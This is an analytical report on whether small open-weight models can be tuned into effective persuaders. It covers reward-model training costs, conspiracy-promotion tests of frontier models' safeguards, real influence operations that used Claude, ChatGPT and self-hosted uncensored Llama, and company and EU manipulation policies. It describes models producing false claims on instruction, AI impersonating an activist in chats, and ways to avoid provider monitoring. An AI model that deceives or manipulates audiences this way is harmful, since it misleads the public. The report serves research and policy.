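
Across the two models, the reward model added 2.32 points (95 per cent interval 1.89 to 2.75). It helped the small model more, which reduced the large model's lead from 1.7 points to 0.8.

Imitation added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. One likely reason is that a single person's change of opinion is a noisy measure of how good the chatbot's arguments were. The researchers picked the conversations after which people's opinions had changed most, allowing for their starting views and backgrounds, but many of those people may have been easy to persuade that day.

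The test of imitation also had a flaw, because the researchers randomly assigned one of the study's eight persuasion instructions to the other versions but not to those trained to imitate. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the training with that of the instructions. The reward model's gain doesn't have this problem, because it appeared both with and without the instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues think a reward model could do even better. Theirs chose among drafts that all followed the same instruction, so it could pick the best of 12 stories but couldn't replace a story with a list of facts.

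### Which frontier model it matched

The August 2024 GPT-4o scored 8.55 points in the same experiment, 0.4 points below the small model with its reward model. Only about 700 people talked to that version of GPT-4o, so the gap is uncertain by about a point in either direction.

That version of GPT-4o was fairly easy to match. GPT-3.5, an older and much cheaper model, scored 8.38. GPT-4.5 scored 11.44, about 2.5 points above the small model with its reward model, and that gap is too large to attribute to chance. So even within this experiment, the small model matched one frontier model but scored well below another.

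The March 2025 GPT-4o scored higher still, at 11.76 points, but in a later experiment with its own control group. Two models were in both experiments, and their scores give some idea of how comparable the results are. The August 2024 GPT-4o barely changed, from 8.55 to 8.62, while GPT-4.5 fell from 11.44 to 10.51. A one-point difference between the experiments may therefore not reflect a real difference in persuasiveness, but the small model trailed the March 2025 GPT-4o by 2.8 points.

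Large developers could use a reward model too. In the later experiment, with 20 drafts per turn, it raised the March 2025 GPT-4o to 12.74 points. But its average gain for commercial models was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

This raises a doubt about the small model's 3-point gain. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B generic chat training themselves instead of using Meta's chat version. Developers can do this training better, as Alibaba did with Qwen1.5-72B. If Meta's chat version is also better, a person who downloads it starts above 6 points, and a reward model would probably add less than 3.

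### The loss of accuracy

The reward model also made the two Llama models slightly less accurate. The share of their claims that an AI fact-checker rated as accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. This isn't surprising, since the reward model had learned to predict changes of opinion, whether or not the claims were true. Imitation raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points, without a detectable gain in persuasion.

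A loss of 2.22 points is small compared with the 12.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. Even without the reward model, about three in ten of the small model's claims were inaccurate, but GPT-4.5 was no more accurate in the same experiment.

Making things up doesn't seem to help a persuader much. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive and, if anything, slightly less.

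The reward model also does not seem to have worked mainly by adding facts. It increased the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. At the study's average of 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. The rest may have come from more relevant facts or a tone that people liked better.

### What the reward model cost

The very low cost estimates for persuasion training are for imitation training, which had no detectable effect. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B this way on 9,270 persuasive conversations takes a single chip less than an hour per pass. The reward model, which did work, needed help from OpenAI and far more data.

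Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations between people and chatbots. At an average of nine minutes each, that is about 8,400 hours. At an assumed rate of £10 an hour, paying participants for the conversations alone would have cost about £84,000. Recruitment fees and pay for the time people spent on questionnaires would add to that.

The main text of the preprint describes these as conversations with GPT-4o, but the supplement describes them as the complete chat data from the first experiment. In that experiment, GPT-4o held only about 32,000 of the persuasive conversations, and 12 other models held the rest. For someone trying to copy the work, the choice of chatbot probably matters less than having the opinion ratings people gave before and after, which ordinary chat logs don't include. The researchers published their code and aggregated results but kept the conversations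 private to protect participants.

The researchers made the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. They split the conversations at each turn and made several training examples from each piece, well over a million in all. OpenAI charges for fine-tuning by the token, so this alone would have been expensive.

The chatbot was also open to supervision by OpenAI, because the reward model ran on OpenAI's servers and every draft from the small model had to go there for a score. For the roughly 1,600 people who talked to Llama-3.1-8B with the reward model alone, that meant sending about 92,000 drafts. A propagandist who copied this system exactly could run the small model without any provider seeing it, but OpenAI could still see the conversations and cut off access to the reward model.

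Running costs are a smaller obstacle. In the ad experiment by Chen and colleagues, running the chatbot cost about 5 cents per conversation, while recruiting each participant cost more than $3.60. If each draft costs as much as an ordinary reply, writing 12 drafts per turn would raise the chatbot's cost to about 60 cents per conversation, plus the cost of scoring. That is still much less than the cost of recruitment.

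| Input | In the experiment | Could an outsider avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Llama-3.1-8B | It is free to download |
| Imitation training | 9,270 conversations, a few hours on one chip | Yes, since it had no detectable effect |
| Human data | 56,283 conversations, about 8,400 hours | Perhaps, with less data or AI listeners, but the experiment tested neither |
| Reward model | Fine-tuned GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers | Perhaps, with an open-weight model, but the experiment didn't test one |
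| Extra drafts | 12 per turn | Partly, though fewer drafts would probably mean a smaller gain |

The researchers also had access to Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer, though someone working only with an 8-billion-parameter model wouldn't need anything like it.

A government or a large political campaign could afford the total of perhaps £100,000 or more, plus the staff to do the work, but a person acting alone probably could not. Most of this cost is one-off, however. If someone published a reward model that worked on people and ran on an ordinary computer, everyone after them would pay only to run it. The critics' claim about low-resource actors is therefore more convincing as a forecast than as a description of what such actors can do today.

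### Training against AI listeners

Human conversation is the most expensive item on the list, so the obvious way to save money is to train with AI listeners instead. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) did this with Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. The small model argued for claims taken from sources such as debate websites and Reddit, and another language model responded with its own position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The small model received a larger reward the further the listener moved towards the claim, and training adjusted the small model's parameters to increase that reward. Unlike the reward model in the conversation study, which only picked among drafts, this training changed the chatbot itself.

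The scoring comes from Bayesian persuasion, a part of game theory about someone who influences a decision by choosing what information to reveal. The persuader's gain is

gain = v(μ) − v(μ₀)

Here μ₀ is the listener's belief before the conversation, μ is the belief afterwards, and v is how much the persuader values the position the listener takes given a belief. In these tests v is the number on the 1–7 scale, so a gain of 0.5 means the listener moved half a point.

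Over three rounds of argument, training raised the small model's average gain from 0.21 to 0.38. The listener was a version of Llama-3.1-8B. Against the same listener, GPT-4o gained 0.62 and DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese open-weight model, gained 1.27. Training closed only about a sixth of the gap between the small model and DeepSeek-R1.

How closely the small model matches DeepSeek-R1 depends on the listener, however. When a Mistral model listened, training raised the small model's gain from 1.34 to 1.67, closing about 70 per cent of the gap with DeepSeek-R1's 1.81. With a Qwen listener, training closed about a quarter of the gap. The small model had practised only on the Llama listener, so its improvement with the other two means it learned more than how to exploit one model's quirks. But even before training, it moved the Mistral listener further than DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama listener.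 Because the choice of listener matters this much, we can't infer from these results how far the same arguments would move people.

All of these gains are changes in AI models' answers. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read 149 transcripts and judge whether the AI listener had reacted plausibly. They generally found its reactions plausible, but nobody measured whether they changed their own minds. Cheng and You also cite earlier work in which a language model's ratings of persuasiveness agreed poorly with people's.

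The training might still carry over to people. Dalmiere and colleagues made a small model more persuasive to human readers through fine-tuning, though with written texts and different data. Testing Cheng and You's model in conversations with people, before and after training, would help settle this. If the gain carried over, much of the £84,000 would be avoidable.

### Hosted and self-hosted models

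A low-resource actor can pay to use a frontier model on its developer's servers instead of building its own. The frontier model is more persuasive, but it has safeguards, and the provider may monitor its use.

Costello and colleagues tested how well those safeguards work when someone instructs a chatbot to argue for a conspiracy theory and allows it to invent evidence. The standard GPT-4o tried to persuade people in 97 per cent of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points on a 0–100 scale. A version with almost all its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance, so GPT-4o's safeguards hardly mattered for this kind of misuse.

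Four newer models, all with their normal safeguards, varied much more.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Change in belief (points) | False claims when told to promote the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 did not follow its instructions in nearly four out of five conversations. It refused outright in 15.6 per cent. In 62.5 per cent it argued against the theory it was told to promote, and people then believed the theory less. A propagandist who got these results would probably switch to one of the other three models, so one developer's safeguards do little unless its competitors have them too.

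A provider also can't rely on catching false statements. With both versions of GPT-4o, even the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief by about 11 points. The chatbot could mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out context.

One would expect developers to be strict about conspiracy theories. Arguing for one side of an ordinary political question, such as taxes or tuition fees, is a legitimate use, and commercial models did it effectively in the persuasion experiments. The main risk for a propagandist who uses a hosted model is probably that the provider notices a pattern across many conversations and closes the account. Costello and colleagues didn't test whether providers would catch such a pattern. They also didn't test a self-hosted model, so their results can't show how well a small one would promote conspiracy theories.

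Micah Musser, who also worked on Goldstein and colleagues' report, compared the costs of the two routes in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). Musser estimated that a language model would save a propagandist money even if only about a quarter of its output was usable, and that a very reliable model could cut writing costs by up to 70 per cent. The paper also found that monitoring by providers would add little to a propagandist's costs once good open models were available, and that even governments running many large operations a year were unlikely to save money by training their own model.

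Those estimates date from when usable text was still fairly expensive. A whole conversation now costs 5 cents, so price is no longer much of a constraint. Musser's point about monitoring is more relevant now, but it depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones.

In the conversation study, that lag was small or absent. In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-405B with only generic chat training scored 8.70 points, and the August 2024 GPT-4o scored 8.43. In the second, Llama scored 7.64 and GPT-4o scored 8.55. A propagandist who could rent a server big enough for Llama-3.1-405B could roughly match that version of GPT-4o's persuasiveness without a reward model, 56,283 conversations or an OpenAI account. This is simpler than improving a small model, though it costs more to run. But GPT-4o had become more persuasive by March 2025, which shows how quickly a hosted model can pull ahead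 again.

A weaker model may still be the better choice for an operation that wants to stay hidden. Llama-3.1-8B was about half as persuasive as the March 2025 GPT-4o, or about three quarters as persuasive when used with the reward model. An operation might accept that gap to have a chatbot that no company can switch off. CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, has already turned to self-hosted Llama models. A political campaign that acts openly has less reason to avoid a provider and would probably pay for the better model.

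## What known influence operations have gained from AI

CopyCop is the best-documented influence operation that runs its own language model. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates it with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. The security company Recorded Future reports in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025. Most pose as news outlets for readers in France, Germany or the United States and carry stories meant to weaken support for Ukraine.

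A chatbot writes much of what these sites publish. Recorded Future infers that it is probably an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B, meaning one modified to stop refusing requests. Dougan has spoken in public about an uncensored Llama model, and in a French television interview he showed a script that calls Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines. One CopyCop article also still contained chatbot text giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff of Meta's model. The evidence that CopyCop runs its own Llama is strong, but the exact version is an educated guess. Recorded Future named the two most popular uncensored versions as the most likely candidates.

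Llama-3-8B is the predecessor of the small model in the persuasion experiments, and it too falls far below the EU's threshold. CopyCop uses it mostly to rewrite articles from real news outlets so that its fake outlets look active, and the model is good enough for that. The stories meant to do damage rely on deepfake videos, forged documents and actors posing as whistleblowers, and they probably come from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise or from Dougan himself. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried such a story or been mentioned on social media, while the other 29 just republished rewritten news. CopyCop therefore shows that a small model can produce filler in bulk, including in languages new to the network such as Swahili and Turkish, but it provides little evidence about whether a small model can persuade people.

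The model also makes embarrassing mistakes. A fake exclusive about a planned Russian attack ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Other articles contain chatbot text requesting clarification of the instructions. Recorded Future suspects that removing the refusals also made the model worse at following instructions, which would be a drawback of avoiding ChatGPT.

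The GRU reportedly paid for CopyCop's servers, so CopyCop isn't a clear example of a low-resource actor, but a group without an intelligence agency's money could also run a model this small. Dougan also asked TASS, a Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune a model on. That would teach the model the Russian government's line, but Recorded Future reports no attempt to train a model specifically to change minds.

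DC Weekly, an earlier site linked to Dougan, allows a rare comparison of propaganda before and after AI. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects once it began using AI. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones. But the site's operators may have made other changes when they adopted AI, and a survey experiment can't show whether more people saw the articles.

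### How far operations spread

Investigators usually rate an operation's spread on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. In Category One, the content stays in one community on one platform. In Category Two, it generally appears on several platforms but outsiders don't pick it up, and in Category Three they do. An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media carry its content, Category Five when celebrities or other prominent people amplify it, and Category Six when it leads to a policy response or calls for violence. CopyCop's stories routinely reach Three or Four, and some have reached Five.

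The table compares CopyCop with eight other operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the five that used Claude. Three OpenAI reports describe the three that used ChatGPT: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October).

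| Operation | Who ran it | Model | Main use of AI | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Dougan, with Russian military intelligence | Llama-3-8B, self-hosted | Rewriting news | Usually Three or Four |
| About 70 fake news sites | A French advertising agency | Claude | Writing and rewriting articles | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | A technology company in Istanbul | Claude | Building software, rewriting news | Two |
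| Central African radio | A Russian-speaking coordinator in Bangui | Claude | Scripts and staff management | Four |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One person | Claude | Inventing stories in batches | Three |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | An exiled opposition movement | Claude | Posts, profiles and live chats | Two |
| Posts on US data centres and tariffs | Two groups, probably in China | ChatGPT | Comments and cartoons | One |
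| International Burke Institute | Operators in Russia | ChatGPT | Promotional posts | Low Three |
| "Dark Clark" in Latin America | Operators in Russia | ChatGPT | Internal reports | Five |

CopyCop spread further than most of the other operations in the table, with almost certainly the smallest model. The operations differ in too many other ways for this to show that small models work better, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bigger model brings a bigger audience. A closer comparison isn't possible because Anthropic doesn't say which operation used which model. It says that nearly all the misuse it describes involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that its more powerful Fable and Mythos models were involved only in one case of copying a model's abilities.

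The ratings describe where content travelled, not how many people saw it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives a low Category Four rating to a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Regional news sites had published some of the campaign's articles, but its typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions. The same report puts a Russian operation at the top of Category Three because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeat its content. That operation was linked to Rybar, a network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel.

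Companies also apply the scale unevenly. Anthropic rated the Malaysian platform Category Two because it found no sign that outsiders had picked up the content, but it rated the Bangladeshi operation Category Three without finding any such sign there either. Apparent spread can also be fake. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) revisits a Russian operation that had been rated Category Three partly because of its partnerships with other organisations, but those partnerships later turned out to be probably fictional.

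### Cheaper writing and cheaper staff

Most of these operations used AI to do work they would otherwise have paid people for. The French agency, LKM Company, had Claude write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, roughly 127 for each of its fake news sites. The agency often turned one news story into versions with opposite political slants for different audiences, which suits a business that takes money from any side. The articles were in a fixed format that software could publish automatically. About 70 X accounts matching the sites and more than 250 fake commenters then promoted the articles, but most drew little response from real people.

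The Malaysian platform used AI more for writing software. Its operators had Claude build tools for running about a thousand fake accounts on X, which behaved like ordinary users for a while before joining a campaign. They combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Such views can make a politician look popular, though they don't persuade anyone directly.

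In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking coordinator used Claude to write scripts for a local radio station and to run the station's personnel department. Claude drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored employees' articles against political criteria, and recommended whom to keep and whom to fire. Three Iranian state institutions used Claude to write manuals and campaign plans, including one for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic thinks the Iranian work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. That is plausible, but nobody measured how many hours the operators saved or whether the plans were any good.

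An operation in Bangladesh is a clearer example of a low-resource actor than CopyCop. One person in Gaibandha District used a program named "fake_news_3.py" to request 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time from Claude. Other software turned the results into videos and scheduled them on YouTube up to a month ahead. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Twenty years ago, this would have taken a small newsroom. But Anthropic couldn't identify all the channels that carried the videos, and it found no evidence that they reached an audience beyond the channels it did identify.

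AI also improves the language of influence operations. The Russians promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel, told ChatGPT to hide any sign that the author was Russian. One of their related Telegram channels posed as an American news outlet, but its description included the phrase "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", which ChatGPT could have corrected. Fluent English might keep a reader from dismissing a post at once, so better writing can increase persuasion a little even when the argument stays the same.

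Influence operators often used AI only for routine office paperwork. In the Dark Clark operation, the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, also presents this as the main use. The Chinese groups in OpenAI's June report also used ChatGPT to polish their work reports.

### Where the audiences came from

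The operations that spread furthest reached their audiences through existing broadcasters and state media, not through AI. The Central African scripts reached the public because Radio Lengo Songo, which Russia's Wagner Group created and funded in 2017, broadcast them on FM every day. Four other Claude users wrote for Russian state media such as Sputnik and RT, which already had viewers and subscribers. Anthropic lists radio, satellite and global television as the channels with the widest genuine reach in its cases. AI-written content may account for only a small part of these outlets' reach. One Telegram post that matched Claude's output had about 2,000 views.

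OpenAI's February report includes a case that is close to an experiment on how audience size affects reach. An operator in the Rybar case asked ChatGPT for seven tweets with a single prompt, and six of them later appeared on six different X accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827. The bigger account had more than 700 times as many followers and got about 2,600 times as many views. Audience size explains most of that gap. The remaining factor of three or four in views per follower could come from the wording, the time of day or X's recommendation system. The accounts weren't randomly assigned and views don't measure persuasion, but the result fits the reach equation given earlier.

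Other operations reached readers by getting news outlets to publish their articles. A ChatGPT user probably based in Russia wrote for African news websites as "Dr Manuel Godsin", a supposed expert with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name and no credible evidence that Godsin exists. Godsin's photograph apparently shows a law student from St Petersburg. Iranian operators used the same method to place almost 100 articles under false names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). AI makes it easier to send out many articles, but an editor still has to accept them.

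The International Burke Institute relied on the reputations of real scholars. Its website claimed experts such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the site also listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, who had never heard of the institute. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Copying a real scholar's work costs even less than running a language model, and the result probably looks more credible.

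Dark Clark, the first Category Five operation that OpenAI has disrupted, depended heavily on people. Its operators set up a fake research centre and hired staff in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these employees seem to have written much of the centre's published research themselves. ChatGPT helped with forged leaks. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators also impersonated officials, planted false stories in legitimate media and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. Some of the evidence for these successes comes from the operators' own reports to their bosses, who would have wanted good news.

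In May 2024, none of the first five influence operations OpenAI reported scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Ratings have since reached Category Five, but the later operations owe their high ratings mainly to planted articles, existing outlets and hired staff rather than to better models. Russian propagandists used these methods long before ChatGPT. OpenAI has also examined many more operations since May 2024, so it was more likely to find an unusually successful one.

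DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, distinguishes AI's effect on the production of propaganda from the propaganda's effect on its readers. AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but it remains unclear whether those campaigns change public opinion. The known cases support the claim about production well, but they offer almost no evidence about persuasion because neither company measured anyone's opinion before and after. It is therefore unknown whether a Category Four operation changed thousands of minds or none.

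### Live conversations

Only one of the nine influence operations Anthropic reported clearly used a chatbot to argue with people, even though conversation persuades better than a static message. In that operation, people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, cloned a real activist's Telegram account. They had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to learn the style and then hold political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know that an AI was involved.

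This operation got around the usual shortage of willing listeners by stealing a trusted person's address book. It also studied about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic doesn't know whether any of them changed their minds. The case also can't show that a conversation needs a powerful model, although imitating someone in Persian across a long exchange is probably harder for a model than rewriting a news story.

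Operators use AI for live persuasion more often when a single target is valuable to them. In a surveillance case, someone working in line with Chinese government interests tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. The operator spoke no Arabic, so they used Claude to draft messages in the local dialect and translate replies as they came in. OpenAI's February report describes a romance scam run from Cambodia, in which an AI chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist for a fake dating service. The chatbot then passed its targets, young Indonesian men, to human scammers who used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages. The scheme probably defrauded hundreds of people a month.

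Money may explain the difference. A scammer who can take thousands of dollars from one victim can easily afford the $3.68 that each political conversation cost Chen and colleagues. A propagandist has less reason to pay that for a small shift in opinion that mostly fades. The scammers also had to pay for targeted social media adverts to find their victims.

### What AI companies can't see

Most of these cases come from companies examining their own customers, a method that misses operations that use another company's model or host their own. Recorded Future identified CopyCop's model partly because Dougan talked about it in public and the articles contained obvious errors. A more discreet operator whose model made fewer such errors might have left no clues about which model it used.

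Uneven detection can make self-hosting look rarer than it is. Suppose 100 operations use AI, 60 through a company's service and 40 on their own machines. If investigators find half of the first group but only a tenth of the second, they will know of 30 hosted operations and four self-hosted ones. Self-hosting would then make up about 12 per cent of known cases, although 40 per cent of the operations use it.

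In late 2025, OpenAI got a glimpse of influence work done outside its products. Someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports described a much larger effort that had about 300 operators in one province alone and ran Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines. OpenAI learned about the campaign's progress and the larger effort only because the user asked ChatGPT for help with the reports.

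That case also casts some doubt on the finding that operators mostly use AI for office work. They used ChatGPT to polish reports, while other tools, and perhaps other models, produced the campaign's content. If operators use a model they control for sensitive work and ChatGPT for harmless work, OpenAI will see a lot of paperwork whatever else the operation is doing. Persuasive conversations in private messages would be especially easy to miss, because neither the AI companies nor outside researchers could read them.

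Some operators use American models even though they could avoid them. The two Chinese groups in the June report used ChatGPT to criticise American AI policy, even though Chinese officials favour locally run Chinese models. OpenAI couldn't explain the choice. Possible reasons include convenience and better English.

Low ratings may also reflect early discovery. Anthropic can see an operation while its operators are still planning and writing, and in several cases it closed their accounts before they had built an audience. It says it disrupted the French network early, but that network was already publishing coordinated articles in September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards. The sites therefore had nearly three months or more to attract readers, and most of their articles still drew little observable engagement, so early discovery can't be the whole explanation.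 The campaign against Takaichi, which went ahead despite ChatGPT's refusal, also drew little engagement. OpenAI found videos with at most four views, though by the user's own count platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so the typical operation it catches is probably less ambitious. AI companies are also judging harm done with their own products, so they have a reason to play it down, although OpenAI's publication of a Category Five rating suggests it doesn't always do so. The low reach of most known operations is therefore good evidence that AI-written propaganda often fails, but much weaker evidence about well-run operations that host their own models, which are the least likely to be reported.

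## What could be tracked or regulated instead of training compute

The most direct alternative to counting compute is to measure how persuasive a model is and regulate it accordingly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have policies that could support this, and all three have revised them since early 2025.

### Company policies on persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), the company now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as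 a critical risk.

Persuasion probably fails the last criterion, since opinions usually change slowly and then partly revert. But an election result stands for years even if the voters' new opinions fade within weeks.

OpenAI now handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, through its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society, and pointed to its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where digital content came from. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. A record of where an image came from also doesn't help someone who is arguing with a chatbot that poses as a neighbour.

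OpenAI has since brought persuasion back in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with EU and Californian rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It defines three tiers of severity for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, so OpenAI has set no level of persuasiveness at which it would hold a model back. OpenAI left the tiers out because it considers its approach to manipulation still exploratory, and it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

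OpenAI has moved persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds and so could cover a small model, to the new framework. The new framework generally excludes small models because it applies only to models that the law covers, which in practice are mostly those above a compute threshold.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it defines a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), keeps this level but still labels it exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. The framework doesn't specify how many points of opinion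 change would count as substantial.

This vagueness leaves a lot to the company's discretion. A review of the April 2026 revision, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, credits it with some improvements but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The revision introduced a lower warning level for some dangers, but not for manipulation. Google DeepMind argues that manipulation causes harm slowly and that society can defend itself, so it does not think security measures that would greatly slow innovation are justified.

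Anthropic, like OpenAI, covers manipulation in a compliance document and leaves it out of its main safety policy. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025, covers manipulation.

That framework has two tiers for manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure work in an influence campaign that would normally need several skilled groups. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a whole deceptive campaign with less than 10 per cent human oversight, build relationships and exploit people's trust, and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

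The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes how Anthropic tests for this. Anthropic took a version of the model with most of its refusals trained out and told it to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social networks, which banned accounts and limited posting as real ones do. The model had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting in one scenario and inflame divisions between groups in the other. Its median scores at the hardest setting were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, both in the Tier 2 range.

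Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive. The scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate models near the threshold, and Claude simulated the targets, so nobody knows whether the campaign would have worked on people. That is a fair reading, but it means Anthropic can't use its best test to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

Defenders of compute thresholds need an experiment in which models of different sizes run the same campaign, and the same test comes close to that. Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, scored only 18.5 and 22.0, so running a campaign may depend more on general ability than winning an argument does. Anthropic or someone else would have to test small open-weight models too to settle this.

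### The EU's code of practice

California's law does not count manipulation as a catastrophic risk, so the most likely reason OpenAI and Anthropic cover it in their compliance documents is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. This risk covers persuasion, deception or personal targeting aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

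Signatories must decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares the code with company policies. A companion document, the institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), describes their duty to keep suitable safeguards in place throughout a model's life. Under the code, developers propose what counts as acceptable, so OpenAI can sign it without having any tiers for manipulation.

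Signing the *Code of Practice* is voluntary. The code is a guide to showing compliance with the AI Act, but following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it. More importantly, the code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, which usually means those above the compute threshold. The EU's rule about manipulation therefore usually doesn't apply to small models, even persuasive ones.

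### Models that nobody has to test

All these policies make a developer responsible for its own new models. But the danger critics of compute thresholds describe comes from an older, smaller model that someone else has tuned. The person who tunes it has no duty to test it and no reason to publish the results.

Even the researchers who demonstrated the problem tend to focus on frontier models. In its summary of the conversation study, AISI called for monitoring persuasion in "future frontier models", which would miss the small model that the study had made so persuasive.

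Some company practices would help if developers applied them more widely. Anthropic tests a version of its model that rarely refuses, which is closer to what a propagandist would use, but removing refusals isn't the same as training a model to persuade. Google DeepMind tries to test models with the extra software and computation that users might add, and reserves the right to assess models that aren't on the frontier. It publishes the weights of its small Gemma models, so it would be a natural company to try this first.

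### Designing a test of added persuasion

A useful test would have to measure how much a new model adds to the existing danger. That requires making a serious attempt to make the model persuasive, testing it on real people, and comparing it with the best model anyone can already download.

Simulated audiences and expert ratings cost less than tests on real people, but they can mislead. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments against real comments from r/ChangeMyView, the model scored at about the 78th percentile. Linch contrasts this with the 98th percentile that the same model reached with the forum's actual users in the secret Reddit experiment. The false identities in that experiment may explain part of the gap, but a regulator relying on the contractors' ratings could have underestimated how persuasive the model was.

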